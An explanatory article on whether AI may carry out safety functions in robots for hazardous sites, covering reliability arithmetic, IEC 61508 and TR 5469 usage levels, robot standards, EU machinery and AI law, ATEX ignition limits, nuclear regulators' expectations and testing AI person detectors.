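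Staged release limits the damage if the argument is wrong. The 2021 white paper describes starting with remote control and handing over a few tasks at a time. At first, the software can just advise the operator. Staged release also provides evidence from the real cell, although hours in which an operator quietly corrected the policy shouldn't count as fault-free. Remote control stays available as a backup, so there must also be evidence that the link is reliable.

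### How a team could reach one in a million

No team can run the tracked robot for 3 million hours before deployment, but it can test the policy and the protective stop separately. If the policy drives into something at most once in 1,000 hours, and the whiskers and relay fail to stop the robot at most once in 1,000 contacts, the robot will hit a pipe at most once in a million hours. The policy test requires 3,000 hours without a contact, which ten copies of the robot could complete in under two weeks in mock-up cells. The protective stop test requires 3,000 successful stops, including some with irradiated parts. With 95% confidence in each rate, the team can be at least 90% confident in both.

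Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the stop works as well when the policy fails as it does on the test rig. The policy and the stop could both miss a thin bracket above the height of the whiskers. If 1% of the policy's mistakes involved obstacles like that, the robot would hit something about once in 100,000 hours, ten times the target rate, however reliable the relay was. Before running more test hours, the team should walk through the mock-up looking for anything that neither the camera nor the whiskers would detect.

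## May AI carry out a safety function? Standards and law

A learned detector might pick up a bracket that the tracked robot's whiskers would miss because it sits above them. But once a team relies on that detector to stop the robot, AI is carrying out part of a safety function, and many engineers would object to that.

Opponents of AI in safety functions argue that nobody can show it is dependable enough. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, reports that AI models typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy, far short of what a safety integrity level requires, and that railways therefore keep AI out of these functions. Supporters reply that some dangers can't be recognised from a simple signal. A bumper can't distinguish a person from a trolley, and no single sensor reading reveals a floor that is about to give way. Kindermann, head of functional safety at the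 sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, sees merit in both positions in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025). He expects that after an accident today people would ask why he had used AI, but that one day they may ask why he hadn't.

The railway comparison mixes two units, because accuracy measures a share of decisions and an integrity level is defined by a failure rate per hour. A detector that misses a person in one image out of 100 may detect them in the next image, a thirtieth of a second later. A detector that misses one person in 100 in every image is much worse. If the robot met one person an hour, the detector would fail 0.01 times an hour, which is 10,000 times the upper limit for PL d.

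### What IEC 61508 allows

The current edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, rates software techniques at each safety integrity level (SIL). According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, it recommends against AI above SIL 1 and is neutral at SIL 1. A team can still use AI at the higher levels if it justifies the choice and the independent assessor agrees. The entry covers only AI that corrects faults, a narrower scope than most summaries suggest.

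The same table recommends graceful degradation at every level, and most strongly at SIL 3 and SIL 4. It rates dynamic reconfiguration (moving software onto whatever hardware still works) as poorly as AI. A series of degraded modes that engineers planned and tested in advance therefore fits the standard much better than a controller that works out its response when a fault occurs.

Part of the difficulty is that engineers can measure how often a relay fails, but for software the standard has them rely mostly on rigorous development methods, which become stricter at higher levels. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that this isn't enough for machine learning because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. A team could write flawless training code and still produce a network that classifies a reflection as open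 floor.

The final vote on the first part of the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* (2026), and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The draft scope, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, opens the standard to some AI by sorting AI into three technology classes, which come from the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024.

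### Sorting AI by its job and by how well engineers can check it

TR 5469 contains guidance rather than requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it unchanged as a national standard. TR 5469 first sorts AI by its role. The examples in the table are for the tracked robot.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
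| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make its decisions | Recognises a person and triggers the stop |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but can't make its decisions | Diagnoses a drifting sensor in the stop circuit |
| B1 | Helps only to develop a function that can make automated decisions | Writes code for the stop controller |
| B2 | Helps only in development, with no automated decisions | Suggests test cases for the stop |
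| C | Works outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Drives the robot |
| D | Works outside it, with enough separation to have no effect | Sorts inspection photographs on another computer |

The driving policy belongs in level C rather than D. TR 5469 gives as an example of level C any AI that changes how often the safety system has to act, and a policy that drives badly will press the whiskers more often.

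The report then classifies the technology by how well engineers can check it. For Class I, existing safety standards are sufficient. For Class II, they cover only part of the problem, but engineers can identify extra methods to cover the rest. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. One product can contain several classes. For example, the software library that multiplies a neural network's numbers may be Class I, while the trained network it runs is more likely to be Class II or III.

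Class I AI can take any role under the existing standards. Class II AI can too, but it must meet additional requirements at levels A1 to C. Class III AI is acceptable only at level D. At every other level, learning must stop before deployment. This rule would exclude a failure alarm that retrains itself after every run, if its alarms slow or stop the robot.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) applies the scheme to software that predicts where leaking hydrogen will spread, to help an operator understand the situation. It notes that level D would let the model keep updating in a complex environment, and it calls for a non-AI backup. But if the operator sent a robot into a tunnel because the model predicted clean air, the prediction would affect the risk, and level C would be a more accurate label.

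The weakness of TR 5469 is that it relies on the boundary between Class II and Class III. A detector is in Class II if suitable methods exist to show that it is safe, but whether such methods exist is the question in dispute. The report describes candidate methods, including supervising the AI with fixed constraints and switching to a backup, both familiar from runtime assurance. An assessor still has to decide whether they are enough.

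Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. Part 1 sets requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and for AI as a development tool (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*). Part 2 provides guidance (BSI, *New Work Item Proposal*). Part 3 contains worked examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026 (ISS, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*).

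The draft of IEC 61508 relies on this unfinished work. It covers Class I algorithms directly and Class II algorithms only in combination with TS 22440. For Class III, it allows integrity levels for the hardware that runs the algorithm but not for the algorithm itself, so a SIL-rated chip can run a network that nobody has shown to be safe.

### Standards for robots

ISO 10218:2025, which covers industrial robots and the cells they work in, requires both an emergency stop and a protective stop. The 2011 edition generally required PL d and a structure in which no single fault disables the safety function, whereas the new edition sets requirements for each function. It also lets a robot stay powered but motionless while a person is close, provided the safety system monitors the standstill and cuts the power if the robot moves. The standard excludes underwater and space robots and offers no special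 method for assuring AI.

ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal care robots, and its revision widens the subject to service robots. It treats stability control as a safety-related function alongside stopping and speed limits, which matters for any robot that can fall. The 2014 text also deals with wrong autonomous decisions. Designers can reduce the risk by making the decision more reliable or by limiting the harm that a wrong one can do. For the tracked robot, limiting its speed near pipes is far easier to prove than improving its policy. (ISO 25785-1, for robots that fall without power, is still in development.)

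IEEE 7009-2024 covers fail-safe design for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. It provides procedures for measuring, testing and certifying a system's ability to fail safely, on a scale from weak to strong, and instructions for improving a poor result. The ratings are useful for comparing two designs, but a "strong" rating is not a failure rate and can't replace an integrity level.

Walking robots also now have a test standard, ISO 18646-5, published in July 2026. DIN's *Robotics* (2026) lists it as "Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots: Locomotion for legged robots". The Russian technology site iXBT reported that the tests include stairs, slopes and obstacles, and that speed alone is not enough for a good result. Buyers could use such tests to compare how well robots walk without faults. A good result would not show what happens when a knee locks on the stairs,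 so a team should repeat the tests with injected faults.

### European law

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 (Cristal Standards, 2025). Manufacturers can assess the conformity of most machines themselves, but an independent body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. The body must examine the design, audit the manufacturer's quality system or check each unit. If the learning system is built into the robot and not sold separately, the body assesses only that system.

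The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A person detector that keeps learning in the field clearly qualifies. A network that its maker trained and then froze is harder to classify, because machine learning produced its behaviour but the behaviour no longer evolves. Independent assessment is prudent, since a frozen network can miss a person too.

Under other requirements, neither a fault in the control system's hardware or logic nor the loss of a wireless link may create a hazard. Machines designed to operate with some autonomy must stay within their defined task and movement space and record data on safety-related decisions. An autonomous mobile machine also needs a supervisory function that lets a person remotely stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position.

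The regulation doesn't apply to machinery for a nuclear installation, such as a robot for a contaminated cell, if complying with it could undermine the installation's nuclear safety. This exclusion might cover a robot whose mandatory stop would leave it blocking a shielding door, but its makers would then have to satisfy the nuclear regulator instead.

The EU AI Act is a separate law, and an amending regulation, 2026/1744, has delayed its duties for high-risk systems. The regulation appeared on 24 July 2026 and came into force three days later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The law firm CMS gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The duties include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. A developer can achieve robustness partly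 through backup or fail-safe plans.

Disagreement over industrial AI nearly derailed the AI Omnibus negotiations. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, describes how the European Parliament tried to exempt regulated products, including machinery, because they already face sectoral rules. Sources differ on the outcome for machinery. CMS and Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* both include it under the August 2028 date, while Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that machinery with AI components now has to comply only with the sectoral safety rules, which must give equivalent protection. Robot makers should therefore plan around the Machinery Regulation and its 2027 date rather than assume they have until 2028.

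The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component. A feature that only helps the user or improves performance isn't automatically high-risk, provided its failure wouldn't endanger anyone. The law firm Paul, Weiss stresses that classification depends on realistic failures as well as the stated purpose. A maker couldn't avoid the rules by calling its person detector a convenience feature if the robot would hit people without it.

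### Where the robot can ignite the air

In a gas plant or coal mine, a robot can cause an explosion. The EU's ATEX directive, 2014/34/EU, grades equipment by the faults it can suffer without becoming an ignition source. Category 1 equipment, for places where gas is present for long periods, must stay safe even with two independent faults. Category 2, for places where gas is likely to occur occasionally, must stay safe with the faults engineers normally expect. Category 3, for places where gas is rare and brief, must be safe only in normal operation.

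Mining equipment has its own categories, M1 and M2. M1 equipment must keep working in an explosive atmosphere, while operators must be able to switch off M2 equipment when gas appears. An M1 robot that encounters gas deep in a mine may therefore drive out, but an M2 robot has to stop where it is.

Switching off the robot doesn't make it safe immediately either. If its motor drivers contain 1,000 microfarads of capacitors charged to 48 volts, the capacitors store ½CV², or 1.15 joules, about 4,000 times the smallest spark energy that can ignite methane. A single spark wouldn't release all of it, but designers have to enclose, drain or limit such stored energy.

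Compensating for a fault can also create an ignition source. The tracked robot's weak motor needs 2.5 A instead of 2.0 A for the same work. Heating in the winding rises with the square of the current, so it increases by 56%. If the healthy motor's surface runs at 90°C in a 40°C tunnel, the weak one could reach 118°C. That exceeds the 100°C limit for equipment approved to temperature class T5. An adaptive controller that keeps the robot moving smoothly could therefore take it outside its approval, so the software needs a temperature limit that no control policy can override.

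ATEX has no special provisions for AI, but its rules on safety devices favour simple ones. Safety devices must work independently of the devices that control normal operation, and safety-related switching should generally act directly, without a software command in between. A neural network that estimates the risk of explosion fits these rules poorly compared with a gas sensor that trips a relay, but it could still warn the operator earlier.

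IECEx is an international certification scheme based on the IEC 60079 standards for equipment in explosive atmospheres. Its test reports can support approval in many countries, but an IECEx certificate doesn't replace the ATEX procedure for equipment sold in the EU. Approval under either scheme covers a particular design, so a team may need to go back to the certifier if it adds a camera or if a software update increases the motor current.

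### What nuclear regulators expect

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets goals rather than listing permitted technologies, and the site operator has to show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. An operator may therefore propose AI, but has to justify it. For computer-based safety systems, ONR's inspectors look for evidence both that the developers worked to a high standard and that independent examination and testing support confidence in the finished product. Good development practice is weak evidence for a trained network, so the justification has to rely more on the independent tests.

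In September 2024, ONR and its American and Canadian counterparts published shared principles for AI in nuclear applications. The principles base the effort needed on the consequences of an AI failure and the AI's degree of autonomy. They recommend starting from existing nuclear engineering practice because standards specific to nuclear AI don't yet exist. Under these principles, software that labels photographs needs far less evidence than software that decides whether to drive a robot past a contaminated pipe. ONR's preference for single-purpose safety systems is hard to reconcile with using one large model both to drive the robot and to protect people from it.

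The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), whose contributors include a former ONR inspector, gives guidance on using AI in safety functions. AI uses methods very different from those that conventional safety standards recommend, so developers must provide other safety arguments to make up for the difference. The guidance recommends a precautionary approach where the consequences could be severe and there is real uncertainty. It also calls for strict version control of training data as well as software.

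For now, this makes a conventional stop that doesn't use AI by far the easiest design to defend at a British nuclear site. The position is reasonable for the tracked robot, whose whiskers and relay already work. It would be harder to defend for a hazard that only AI can detect, because excluding the AI would leave that hazard uncontrolled.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | After a fault | On AI |
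|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | 2010 edition current; vote on new Part 1 closed in November | Reach or maintain a safe state | Not recommended above SIL 1; draft admits Class II with TS 22440 |
| TR 5469 and TS 22440 | Report published in 2024; specification in development | Constrain the AI or switch to a backup | Usage levels and technology classes |
| IEEE 7009 | Published in 2024 | Show how well the system fails safely | Covers autonomous systems of any kind |
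| ISO 10218 | Published in 2025 | Stop, with requirements for each function | No special method |
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition, with a revision | Stop safely and keep stable | Make decisions more reliable or less harmful |
| ISO 18646-5 | Published in July 2026 | Not a safety standard | Tests how legged robots perform |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Control faults and lost links must not create hazards | Independent assessment of self-evolving safety components |
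| EU AI Act | High-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | Stay robust, for example with a backup | Machinery follows sectoral rules |
| ATEX | In force | Don't ignite gas, even with one or two faults in the higher categories | No special provisions |
| ONR's approach | Goals, with principles for AI from 2024 | Show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable | Allowed if the operator can justify it |

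### Recognising a person

Person detection in humanoids is a good test of these rules because it is needed and the technology is arriving before the standards. Agility's Digit 5 already stops or sits when somebody comes too close. Mint reported that Nvidia's new safety system for humanoids interprets sensor data about hazards and decides whether the robot should stop or continue. Nvidia's Amit Goel argues that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often. Frequent communication may well make stops less disruptive, but each extra connection could also let a fault in one spread to the other.

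A factory can often detect people without recognising them. A light curtain across a doorway stops the robot when anything breaks the beams, and makers can certify it to a high level. The stop signal can travel over ordinary Wi-Fi. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes PROFIsafe, a protocol that treats the network as untrustworthy. Its messages carry a sequence number and a checksum, and a watchdog checks that they arrive on time, so the robot can stop if a message is missing, late or corrupted. Detecting people without recognising them works for a fixed work area but not for a humanoid walking through a collapsed building, where there is no doorway to guard and rubble would constantly set off a simple proximity sensor.

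How far away must the detector recognise somebody? In simplified form, the minimum distance is:

S = v_p(t_d + t_s) + v_r t_d + b

Here v_p is the person's walking speed, t_d the detection time, t_s the time the robot needs to become safe, v_r the robot's speed and b its braking distance. Safety engineers usually assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. If the robot walks at 1 metre per second, detects a person in 0.3 seconds, brakes within half a metre and needs 2 seconds to halt and sit, the required distance is about 4.5 metres. If detection took 0.5 seconds, the distance would be about 5 metres. The calculation does not allow for a fall, so a 1.8-metre-tall robot that might topple needs almost 2 metres more.

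The safety function also covers everything that happens after detection until the robot is safe. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* observes that research on balance aims to keep robots upright or soften their falls, rather than to certify a protective stop. If a learned policy controls the legs while the robot sits down, AI carries out part of the safety function even if a light curtain detected the person.

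### Evidence that would let AI in

The risk depends on whether the AI can only add stops or can also prevent them. Suppose a robot has a conventional scanner that stops it for any nearby object. If an AI person detector can only trigger further stops, missing a person leaves the robot as safe as it would be with the scanner alone, although unnecessary stops would still be dangerous for a robot that has to keep balancing. If the detector can override the scanner when it classifies an object as a box, a mistake could injure somebody. For robots that can stop safely, regulators could reasonably accept a detector that only adds stops much sooner than one that can override the scanner.

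A detector needs far less testing if it works alongside a scanner than if it works alone. Suppose somebody steps into the robot's path once every 10 hours, and the team wants fewer than one dangerous miss in a million hours. A detector working alone can miss no more than one person in 100,000, and showing that with 95% confidence would take 300,000 encounters without a miss. If a scanner already misses no more than one person in 1,000 and the two fail independently, the detector can miss up to one in 100, and showing that would take 300 encounters without a miss.

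Before testing, the team would have to specify which people the detector must recognise. In hazardous places, these include somebody in a bulky protective suit, somebody half hidden by dust and a casualty lying under rubble. Three hundred walks past the robot by one engineer in a bright laboratory would not be enough to show that it can recognise them. Independent testers should choose the people, clothing, positions and lighting, and count a miss whenever the robot recognises somebody too late to stop. They should also look for cases where different detection methods miss the same person. For example, a scanner that sweeps at knee height and a network trained mainly on pictures of people standing up can both miss a casualty on the floor.

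Any change to the software or its trained weights after these tests would require new ones. The team should also inject hardware faults, such as flipped bits and frozen images, and confirm that the robot treats an uncertain result as a person. Testers need to report unnecessary stops per hour as well.

A robot whose detector can only add stops could collect much of the remaining evidence while it works. Whenever the scanner stopped the robot for a person the detector had not reported, the log would record a miss by the detector. The log would not include people missed by both systems, so someone would also have to review a random sample of the camera recordings before letting the detector override the scanner.
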